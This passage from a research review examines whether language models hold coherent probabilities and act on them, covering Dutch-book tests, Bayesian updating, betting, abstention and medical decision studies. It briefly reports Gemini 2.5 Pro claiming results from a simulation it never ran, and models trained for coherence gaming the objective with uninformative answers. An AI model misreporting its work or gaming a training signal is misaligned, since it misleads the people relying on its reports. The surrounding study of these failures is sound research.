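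| Method | Average sum | Average distance from 1 | Leaned "yes" to both (of 480 pairs) | Leaned "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.74 | 0.29 | 4 | 196 |
| Verbalized probability | 1.05 | 0.12 | 47 | 10 |

The same model therefore looks too reluctant to agree by one method and slightly too willing by the other. The verbalized probabilities broke the rule less, but they were crude, with 70% of them either 0.05 or 0.95. Li and colleagues write that a language model "has no single probability for an answer". On this evidence, a researcher who reports a model's credence should at least say how they got it.

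### Is predicting text an action?

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, call a model's token probabilities its "revealed belief". Economists use the phrase differently, for a degree of belief inferred from choices. Applying it to token probabilities assumes that predicting text expresses a belief about the world.

Researchers tested 12 open-weight models from around May 2024. They first asked the models multiple-choice questions, such as how likely a fair die is to land on 2. Then they gave the models an unfinished text that described a die, said that every face was equally likely, and ended with "The die lands on face", and recorded the probability each model gave to each number coming next.

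Many of the models, especially the large ones, answered the question about a single die correctly but gave lopsided probabilities when continuing a text about a roll, usually favoring the first option. Before the models were trained to follow instructions, their probability for the worst-predicted face was off by an average of 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. If the text mentioned an earlier roll, which should have made no difference, the error grew to between 13 and 41 points. Training the models to follow instructions didn't reduce these errors. The text predictions were sometimes better than the stated answers. When the text said that the roll was even, the models gave almost no probability to odd numbers, but they often answered multiple-choice questions about such cases incorrectly.

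Inferring a model's credences from its token probabilities is in one way better founded than most inferences from behavior, because we know what the first stage of training rewarded. Developers score the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so a model that had learned perfectly would report its honest credence about the next token. But that credence is about what somebody will write, which can differ from what is true. For example, a person who knows that dice are fair might still expect a novelist to have the gambler roll a six.

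*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a proof that makes exact the difference between predicting what a writer will say and having an opinion about whether it is true. Suppose one author wrote half of a model's training text and always asserts some claim, while another wrote the rest and always denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time and the second only 20% of the time. A perfect predictor will then give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal opening and 0.2 after a casual one. More data wouldn't change these probabilities, because they are the right predictions. The model's token probabilities reflect a consistent estimate of who is writing and show no opinion of its own about the claim.

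Mondal and colleagues' result could have a similar explanation. Their "stated answers" were also token probabilities, measured after an exam question instead of partway through a story about a die. Exam answers and stories are different kinds of writing, so a good predictor could give different probabilities in each without being insincere in either.

Training a model to answer questions makes its token probabilities more like actions, since they now determine what the model itself will say. If someone asks it to pick "Left" or "Right" at random and it nearly always picks "Left", its behavior is biased, but that isn't much evidence that it expects other people to pick "Left".

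*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats the token probabilities of possible answers as the model's internal belief state, and examines how they change as the model repeatedly reads its own earlier answers. The probabilities drifted at first and settled only after enough repetitions, whereas coherent credences shouldn't move in any predictable direction when a model rereads its own guesses. This is a reason to be wary of the first measurement, even if token probabilities are beliefs.

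### Dutch books

Researchers can test a model's probabilities for coherence without deciding what the probabilities measure or waiting to see what happens. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. A bettor who used those probabilities as prices would pay $1.10 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Only one ticket can pay, so the bettor would lose 10 cents either way. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would lose money by selling both tickets at those prices.

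A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved that a trader can make one against a set of stated probabilities if and only if no single probability distribution fits them all. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books and reported that ChatGPT was.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how large a guaranteed profit could be made by betting against each of 15 models. They chose 100 cases, each a stock on a particular day in late 2025, and showed the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's return into a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, with one standard deviation as the boundary between small and large. These four ranges can be combined into 14 events that are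 neither impossible nor certain, such as "a small fall or a small rise". The models gave each event's probability in a separate conversation.

Andrews and Sarkar used a *linear program*, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, because checking each event only against its negation would miss many contradictions among 14 probabilities. The program finds the combination of bets whose lowest profit for the trader across the four ranges is highest. The total stake can't exceed $1, since otherwise the trader could multiply any profit by betting more.

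In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. If tickets that pay $1 are priced at these probabilities, a trader can buy a third of a ticket on each of the narrow events and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel, and the trader keeps a third of the difference in price, or about 1.1 cents.

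The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 20 cents. The other 13, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. Andrews and Sarkar left each model on its default reasoning setting, so the ranking might change if all of them reasoned at length.

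The guaranteed profit per dollar also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. To make them coherent, at least one answer has to move by that much, and none has to move further. In the first example, the trader makes 10 cents on two $1 tickets, or 5 cents per dollar, and changing 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 makes the answers coherent. So if Mistral Small has coherent credences about these stocks, at least one of its 14 answers typically misstates them by 20 percentage points or more. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure is only 0.2 points.

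More coherent models also tended to make more accurate forecasts, although the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average squared errors ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and a model that always answered 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

### One conversation or many

GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to the questions. One note was "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". In another, the person asking reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, whichever event the question was about. The worst of these notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. A likely reason is that they pulled the answers toward 70% for both an event and its negation, which can't both be that likely.

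When the model instead saw all 14 events in one question, the incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with forecasting questions, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three models on 30 groups of related questions. When they asked each question in a new conversation, the models broke the rule being tested in more than half of the groups in almost every comparison. When they asked a group's questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of groups and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30.

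Filbry and colleagues seem right to conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't carry a common set of beliefs from one conversation to the next. A model that has just written 0.6 for an event can easily write 0.4 for its negation without having had a view about either beforehand. Agreement between separate conversations is harder to produce this way, so it is better evidence that the model had a credence before anyone asked.

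It isn't clear, however, that a model's probabilities should agree across different roles. An actor doesn't contradict himself by playing an optimist on Monday and a pessimist on Tuesday. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, therefore recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing it only within that role.

### Changing probabilities in response to evidence

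Coherence also constrains how a model should respond to new information. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that a machine is faulty. It also says that an alarm would sound 90% of the time if the machine were faulty and 30% of the time if it weren't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a fault after the alarm sounds:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43.

If the model says 0.7 instead, it has contradicted its own earlier numbers, and we don't need to inspect the machine to know it.

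In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) asked models for their initial probabilities for four hypotheses and for how likely the evidence would be under each. They then measured how far the models' final probabilities were from the ones Bayes' rule would give. The models didn't follow the rule consistently.

The order of the evidence can also affect the stated probability, although the rule gives the same answer in any order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence at different positions among nine items of neutral filler. In four of the models tested, the evidence changed the stated probability more when it came first.

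Some of language models' apparent successes come from easy tests. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that GPT-4o and a Claude model, like people, gave final probabilities that roughly matched their own starting assumptions. But in at least 95% of cases, the models had given the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires complete certainty in the other hypothesis, so a model only had to answer with a number near 100% to pass.

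*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models trained only to predict text followed Bayes' theorem more closely than smaller ones. Reasoning before answering also helps a great deal. Filbry and colleagues invented protein classes and laboratory tests, told the models exactly how likely each result was for each class, and asked for new probabilities after each test. Models that answered immediately did badly, while recent models that reasoned first were almost exactly right.

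In a harder version, the answer had no simple formula and required a computer simulation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run code, it identified the need for a simulation but sometimes reported results from one it had never run. A model can therefore give a convincing but false account of where its stated probability came from. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and came close to the right probabilities.

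The models' successes in the protein task are mostly evidence that they can calculate, because the question contained everything they needed. A student can likewise solve a textbook problem about an imaginary disease without believing that anyone has it.

### What follows from incoherence

Andrews points out that, by de Finetti's theorem, if a model's answers to a set of questions allow no Dutch book, no other test of those answers can show that they break the rules of probability. But passing a Dutch book test is little evidence that the probabilities are sensible. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is coherent but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

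A model trained to be coherent can learn to state probabilities that are coherent but uninformative. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a program that searched for Dutch books in their answers. This cut the guaranteed profit from betting on a statement and its negation about a hundredfold, but in half of the runs the models achieved this by giving uninformative answers. A model that answers 0.5 to every question and to its negation can never lose money on the pair. Adding a reward for calibration solved the problem in the smaller models.

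Failing a coherence test doesn't prove that a model has no beliefs. People often fail such tests too. When they judge three or more competing possibilities separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1, but nobody concludes that they have no opinions. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' errors resembled people's in several ways. The resemblance isn't complete, since Qwen's token probabilities for the three labels in Li and colleagues' study added up to only 0.71 on average.

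How much incoherence matters depends on its size and on what the observer wants to know. If the error is 0.2 points, the observer can still read the model's answer as its credence. If the error is 20 points, the observer might still be fairly sure that the model thinks rain is more likely than snow, but the exact number is nearly worthless. If the answer also changes when someone mentions something irrelevant, such as a phone battery, it may depend more on how the question is worded than on what the model thinks.

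A model could also have incoherent credences and report them honestly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes this point about decision makers in general, whose choices may follow the probabilities they state even if those probabilities don't fit together. A model's stated probabilities can also be coherent without influencing what it does. It might say there is a 43% chance that the machine is faulty, which follows from its earlier numbers, and then leave it running when even a 10% chance would have been reason enough to switch it off.

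## Whether language models act on the confidence they report

Researchers can test whether a model acts on its stated probabilities by asking it how likely something is and then giving it a choice that should depend on the answer. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* with seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models bet on future events, decided whether to look up an answer, and responded to a user who told them they were wrong. In all three tests, the models' choices often conflicted with the confidence they reported.

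The bets used 366 Metaculus questions that opened after the models' training data ended, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues first measured each model's confidence as both a verbalized probability and a token probability. In a separate conversation, they gave the model an imaginary $100 and a market price based on the Metaculus forecast, and told it to bet. In one version the model had to maximize its average winnings, and in the other its utility was logarithmic, so the Kelly criterion gave the best stake.

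Each model bet on the side implied by its reported confidence at most 79% of the time, and it was common for the GPT models to bet on the wrong side more than half the time. In the logarithmic version, most models' bets were further, on average, from the bets implied by their confidence than a bet of zero would have been.

Most of the models seemed able to bet correctly. Pal and colleagues had also offered them bets on a fair coin, with heads priced at 25 or 75 cents. Six of the seven always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also staked exactly the right amount. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, sometimes chose the wrong side.

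### What could reverse a bet

The models stated their confidence before seeing the price, but bet after seeing it. As with the man and the bookmaker, the offer could have changed their credences. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and then sees a price of 50 cents. With logarithmic utility, it should stake $40 on Yes. If it averages its credence with the price and arrives at 60%, it should still bet on Yes, but stake only $20. Averaging can't move a credence past the price, so it can explain bets that are too small but not bets on the wrong side.

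A model might bet on the wrong side because it misunderstands the odds. If it gives an event a 40% chance and a Yes ticket costs 20 cents, it should buy Yes, even though the event probably won't happen. A model that always backs the more likely outcome would buy No. A model might also make the opposite mistake and always buy the cheaper ticket. The coin test can't rule this out, because the cheaper ticket is the right choice in every coin bet. On the Metaculus questions, a model following this rule would buy Yes at 20 cents even if it thought the chance was only 5%.

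The inconsistency could also come from how confidence was measured. To get token probabilities, Pal and colleagues asked models to answer "T" if they thought the event would happen and "F" if not. Token probabilities can exaggerate a credence, so a model with a credence of 0.6 might put 98% on "T". If the price is 80 cents, it should buy Yes at a probability of 98% but No at 60%. A model that bet No would then be acting correctly on its credence and still count as inconsistent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the verbalized probabilities also often disagreed with the bets.

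A third possibility is that the models had no stable credence to act on. The betting prompt told them to form their own estimate, so they may have produced a different one from the first. When an estimate is close to the price, even a small change can move it to the other side. If a model's typical disagreement with the price is about as large as the random error in each of its estimates, and both follow a bell curve, two estimates will fall on the same side of the price only about two thirds of the time.

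But random variation can't explain why some models chose the wrong side more than half the time, since two unrelated estimates should agree about half the time unless they lean in opposite directions. The models' bets were also fairly stable, with a correlation of about 90% between the sides a model chose in the two versions of the test. Something seems to have guided the bets consistently, perhaps a simple rule about prices or an estimate that changed predictably once the price appeared. Researchers could tell which by comparing each bet with the estimate the model made just before placing it.

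Pal and colleagues think that poor measures of confidence and unstable beliefs probably both contribute. Their result is good evidence that an observer can't predict these models' bets from their stated probabilities, but much weaker evidence that the models believed one thing and knowingly bet on another.

### Looking up answers and giving way to users

In the second test, which didn't involve prices, Pal and colleagues asked models 400 trivia questions and told them that, if they were unsure, they could use a search tool that would reliably give correct answers. The researchers assumed only that a model should search more often when it was less confident, not that it should search below any particular level of confidence.

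They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated a *rank correlation* between confidence and how often the model answered without searching. The correlation is 1 if the model searched less with every step up in confidence, −1 if it searched more with every step, and 0 if there was no overall pattern. Most correlations were positive but well below 1. Mistral Small's verbalized probabilities and Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities were almost unrelated to how often those models searched.

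In the third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and Pal and colleagues recorded whether it kept the answer. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident. For the three open-weight models, they also measured confidence by asking each question 100 more times and counting how often the model gave the same answer. These are the average rank correlations across four sets of questions, covering computer code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics:

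| Model | Using token probabilities | Using repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not measured |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not measured |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not measured |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

GPT-4o did well here despite betting poorly, so consistency in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. Llama's score depends heavily on how its confidence was measured. On general facts, it was −0.89 with token probabilities and 0.64 with repeated answers. Llama would appear to abandon the answers it was surest of under the first measure, but to behave fairly sensibly under the second.

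Rank correlations also do not measure the size of an effect. A model that kept 90% of its least confident answers and 91% of its most confident ones could score 1, even though its confidence barely affected which answers it kept. With only ten groups, a few chance differences can change the score substantially.

Pal and colleagues found little sign that better-calibrated models are more consistent. Across eight comparisons, the average rank correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, compared with 0.51 between accuracy and consistency. Individual correlations with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. With seven models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so there is too little data to conclude that calibration makes no difference, but the results do show that researchers can't assume a well-calibrated model will be consistent.

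Pal and colleagues also compared the ways of measuring confidence and found that average consistency was highest for repeated answers, at 0.61, and lowest for verbalized probabilities, at 0.36. But they used repeated answers only in the user-challenge test and verbalized probabilities only in the other two, so the difference may come from the tests.

### Declining to answer

Another way to test whether a model acts on its confidence is to penalize wrong answers and let it decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining earns nothing. A model with a credence of *p* in its answer should give it only if

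*p* − (1 − *p*) × λ ≥ 0, so *p* ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. At 67% confidence, it would lose 2.6 points on average by answering.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten models from 2025 in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using penalties of up to 100 points. The models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty was very high. The table shows results for five of them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of at least 10 points. Scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, so a model that answered every question wrongly would score about −1.

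| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

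Some of these mismatches are small. When Gemini 3 Flash made the wrong choice, its stated confidence differed from the required level by about 14 percentage points on average. For GPT-5 nano, the average was about 46 points, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

This evidence is easier to interpret than the bets because no market price can change the model's opinion. It also doesn't depend on the model's preferences, as long as the model tries to follow the scoring rules in the prompt. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The higher scores in the last column don't prove this, because a model that declined every question would have scored 0, so any rule that made these models decline more often would probably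 have raised their scores.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a much closer link between confidence and behavior in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with an option to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. An increase of 10 percentage points in its original confidence, measured from token probabilities, made it about 12 points less likely to decline. Verbalized confidence also helped predict which questions each model would decline.

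Kumaran and colleagues then changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it was answering. Pushing the activity toward the pattern associated with low confidence made the model decline 66.5% of questions, and pushing it the other way reduced this to 7%. This shows that the pattern affects behavior, but it is less clear that it represents confidence in the answer. They had identified the pattern partly by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to declining, so we would expect changing it to affect how often the model declined.

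The two studies worded the choice differently. Kumaran and colleagues warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer and told it that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In a later test, they told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated level. Wang and colleagues' models had to work out the required level from the penalty. Models may be able to use their confidence when told how, but fail to work out for themselves when their confidence matters. Even explicit instructions didn't always work, since Gemma largely ignored the required level until the researchers tried 20 other wordings of the prompt.

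In a third study, stated confidence predicted whether a model would keep an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence before telling them that they could withdraw an answer. The models then saw each answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In pairs of answers from the same model, a kept answer had a higher rating than a withdrawn one more often than a correct answer had a higher rating than an incorrect one. The difference averaged 16 percentage points.

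We would expect part of this difference from a consistent model, because a model that uses its confidence to choose will follow that confidence even when it is wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could predict, in four models that answered without reasoning first. What remained still helped predict which answers the models would keep, but was no better than chance at predicting which were correct. So when a model reports 90% confidence, the number may partly reflect how ready it is to keep its answer. If so, agreement between its statements and its choices is weaker evidence of a credence than it seems, because both could reflect that readiness.

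These studies support Pal and colleagues' broader finding that some models don't use their stated confidence when they should, but also show that the failure isn't universal. None repeats the Metaculus bets, so it is unclear whether newer models would still choose the wrong side so often. Smolin and Wilder's finding that mismatches are less common in the most capable models suggests that newer models might not.

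### Trust in experts and algorithms

Statements and choices can also disagree when the statement isn't a probability. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

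The same models then bet $100 on either a human expert or an algorithm in six of these tasks. Before each bet, they saw ten past predictions from each and the actual outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the better one would have chosen the algorithm half the time. When the task was to predict student performance, the models chose it 70% of the time. They showed no consistent preference when both predictors were called algorithms, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the bias.

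The typical model was 2.6 times as likely to favor the human in its ratings as in its bets. But the ratings and bets aren't about quite the same thing, since a person could trust cardiologists more than algorithms in general and still bet on an algorithm that had just been right nine times out of ten. Surprisingly, models that stated a preference for humans often bet on the algorithm when the human had the better record.

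Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average difference in trust ratings had almost disappeared, and the newer models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor. Their ratings and bets still didn't match, but the mismatch was the reverse of the one in 2024. All six models favored the human less often in their ratings than in their bets, though the evidence was weaker for two of them.

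Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found a similar gap between stated and revealed preferences. They asked models whether they accepted a general principle, such as sacrificing one life to save five, and then gave them specific choices, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve. For GPT-4.1, the share of general answers that endorsed a principle and the share of specific choices that followed it differed by an average of 37 percentage points. The average difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 36 points.

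Some of these differences aren't contradictions. One general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the matching choice, the model had to play a character called Peter and pick one of two women. A model could sensibly say that most people care more about looks and then have Peter choose the richer woman.

### Trading on prediction markets

Several groups have let models trade on real prediction markets. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi between January 12 and March 9, 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. On Polymarket, where they could search for their own markets, the same models lost an average of 1.1% over four weeks.

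These losses don't show that the models acted against their beliefs, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the trades with stated probabilities. A model that followed its own bad forecasts would also lose money. Most of the settled Kalshi trades were about the weather, and the models that predicted it badly tended to lose the most. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices also reduce returns, even for a trader that acts consistently on its forecasts.

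*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four models made similar predictions but differed sharply in how disciplined their betting was. Someone who saw only the bets could therefore have wrongly concluded that the models held quite different beliefs.

Acting more closely on stated probabilities doesn't necessarily make a model more successful. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculated what different betting rules would have earned on 58 Polymarket bets recommended on the basis of a trading agent's forecasts. Staking $10 on every bet would have lost 10.7% of the money. Staking more when the agent's probability was further from the market price would have lost 55.5%. The agent's forecasts were poor, with an average squared error of 0.33, which is worse than always answering 50%. With only 58 bets, a few large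 mistakes could account for much of the difference.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) found that when a model's forecast is far from the market price, most bets on the forecast lose, but the rare wins can pay enough to make up for the losses. In January 2026, Gemini 3 gave a 22% chance that Dallas would have more than two inches of rain that month, while a Yes contract cost 98 cents. Betting on No returned 1,900%. The bet was good evidence that the model considered the price far too high, but not that it was sure of No, since it still thought Yes was possible.

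## Tests of a model's beliefs that do not assume what it wants

Inferring a model's credence from its bets requires assuming that the model is trying to win, but a model that bets an imaginary $100 may not care whether it wins. Promising to grade its answers by a proper scoring rule has the same weakness. In Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic account of a talk on how language models make decisions, someone suggests putting a scoring rule in the prompt. The speaker doubts that the models would respond to it, because they don't experience rewards as a person does.

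In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Khurram Yamin and colleagues tried to test models' beliefs without payments or assumptions about goals. They relied on being able to start as many fresh copies of a model as necessary. Asking a person for a belief can change what they do next, and paying for both the belief and the action can lead them to hedge. With a model, a researcher can describe a patient to one copy and ask for a probability, then describe the same patient to another copy and ask for a decision. Neither copy sees the other's answer. The researcher can also repeat the question to find out how often the model makes each decision.

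Yamin and colleagues told models that they would be scored by squared error. For three of the four models tested, this changed the reported probabilities about as much as asking again did. Those models may already have been reporting as accurately as they could, or they may have ignored the scoring rule.

### When a decision reveals more than the report

If a reported probability is the credence behind a decision, it should reflect all the model's information that bears on both the decision and the outcome. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of these patients and not in the other 60. If 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 have the disease, the rate is 30% in both groups, so the diagnosis gives no information about who has it beyond the reported probability.

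But if 18 of the 40 and 12 of the 60 are ill, the rates are 45% and 20%. The model has picked out the sicker patients although it gave all 100 the same probability, so it must have used information that its report left out. The condition that Yamin and colleagues test is

Pr(ill | report and decision) = Pr(ill | report).

Calibration can't reveal this kind of problem, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill in both versions of the example. A badly calibrated model can also meet the condition. If it had reported 60% for all 100 patients and made diagnoses unrelated to who was ill, its decisions would still have added nothing.

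The condition should hold whatever the model wants. A model that is worried about missing a case will diagnose more patients, and one that dislikes alarming people will diagnose fewer. But each model should be equally likely to diagnose two patients if it thinks they are equally likely to be ill. A model's choices can be partly random, as long as the randomness is unrelated to who is ill. The condition also holds for agents who weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities, as people often do.

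The one remaining assumption about what the model wants is that the value it places on a decision depends on nothing about the patient except whether the patient is ill. Without this restriction, an observer could explain any set of decisions by supposing that the model liked diagnosing exactly the patients it diagnosed. But a model's real preferences could violate the assumption. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for both old and young patients, although the old ones are more often ill, and diagnoses more of the old ones because it considers missing a disease worse in them. Its decisions would then help predict who was ill, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had an unreported belief about age.

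### Whether choices follow the report

A model that reported random probabilities and made random diagnoses would meet the first condition, because its diagnoses would be unrelated to anyone's health. Yamin and colleagues therefore also test whether choices shift in only one direction as the reported probability rises. If the model can only diagnose a patient or clear them, the share of patients it diagnoses shouldn't rise and then fall.

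Their models had a third option, which was to defer the decision. Deferrals can sensibly become more common and then rarer again, since a doctor is most likely to want more information about the uncertain cases. To allow for this, Yamin and colleagues give each decision *a* a value *d*ₐ, which is how much better it is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. They then require the average value of the chosen decisions,

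*m*(*p*) = Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) × *d*ₐ,

to rise with the reported probability *p*, where *q*ₐ(*p*) is the share of patients with that report for whom the model chooses *a*. In this made-up example, it does:

| Reported chance of illness | Diagnoses (*d* = 1) | Defers (*d* = 0.5) | Clears (*d* = 0) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.13 |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.85 |

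An observer doesn't know a model's values, so a computer searches for the values that best fit its choices, and the model fails the test only if no set of values can explain them. This makes the test very permissive. A model that diagnosed patients less often when it said they were more likely to be ill would pass, because its choices would suit someone who wanted the diagnoses to be wrong.

Both conditions come from a broad definition of a nearly rational agent. Such an agent chooses how often to take each action so as to maximize

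Σ *q*ₐ × (expected utility of *a*) − *C*(*q*),

where *C* is a penalty that depends on the probabilities *q* of the various actions. Depending on the penalty, this describes agents who usually but not always choose the best option, or agents who are reluctant to depart from a habit.

Yamin and colleagues prove that some agent of this kind who sincerely held the reported beliefs could have produced the data if and only if the data meet both conditions. A stricter test based on the same reports, decisions and outcomes would require looking inside the model or assuming more about what it wants.

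The theorem allows choices that stay the same as the report rises, so even the model with random numbers and random diagnoses passes. It behaves like someone who believes the numbers but always follows a habit. Choices that clearly rise with the report are therefore much better evidence than choices that merely never fall as it rises.

### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran these tests on Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5, one with minimal reasoning and one with a lot. Two of the tasks used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used cases generated from an expert's models of how symptoms relate to causes in children with fever and in crying children. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated them five times.

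All 16 combinations of model and task violated the first condition, and correcting the reports for poor calibration didn't change this. To measure how much the reports left out, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the report alone and then from the report and the decision together.

| Model | Average reduction in squared prediction error from adding the decision | Tasks in which choices clearly rose with the report |
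|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The decision clearly improved the prediction in only eight of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. For diabetes, it reduced Llama's error by about 30% but made almost no difference for the other three models. So the reports nearly always left out some information, though often only a little.

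Choices clearly rose with the report in nine of the 16 combinations. Only Llama on the fever task clearly broke the rule. In the other six, including all four models on diabetes, the choices were compatible with either a rise or no change. A model that made nearly the same decision for every patient would produce a result like this, whatever it believed.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were coherent. If a model gives a 40% chance of illness to patients who exercise and 60% to those who don't, and estimates that half of patients exercise, it should give 50% when it isn't told whether a patient exercises. The models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

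### Why a sincere report can fail

Rounding is enough to violate the first condition. Suppose a model thinks half of a group of patients have a 26% chance of heart disease and the other half a 34% chance, and is right about both. It honestly rounds each chance to the nearest 10%, so it reports 30% for everyone, but it diagnoses those whose chance it thinks is above 30%. Of the patients it diagnoses, 34% have heart disease, compared with 26% of the others, so the decision adds information to the report.

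Random error in the reports has the same effect. Suppose the model's credences are again accurate, at 20% for half of the patients and 40% for the rest, but its reports are sometimes ten points off, so that it reports 30% for half of each group. If it diagnoses only the patients it thinks have a 40% chance of being ill, then among the patients with a report of 30%, 40% of those it diagnoses will be ill, compared with 20% of the others.

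Using separate copies of a model can add to this error. If one doctor gives a probability and an equally trained colleague gives a diagnosis, each may notice something the other misses. The diagnosis can then add information to the first doctor's estimate, even though both doctors are sincere and act on what they think. Violations in all 16 combinations are therefore weak evidence that the models were hiding anything. The size of the violations is more informative, because rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% can explain only small ones.

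### Sixteen answers about each case

If a single report measures a belief only roughly, an observer can collect several reports and estimate the belief behind them. Smolin and Wilder did this by asking nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. One was deciding whether to screen patients for chronic kidney disease, using data from a US national health survey. In another, the models read transcripts of other language models playing Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce a higher average result.

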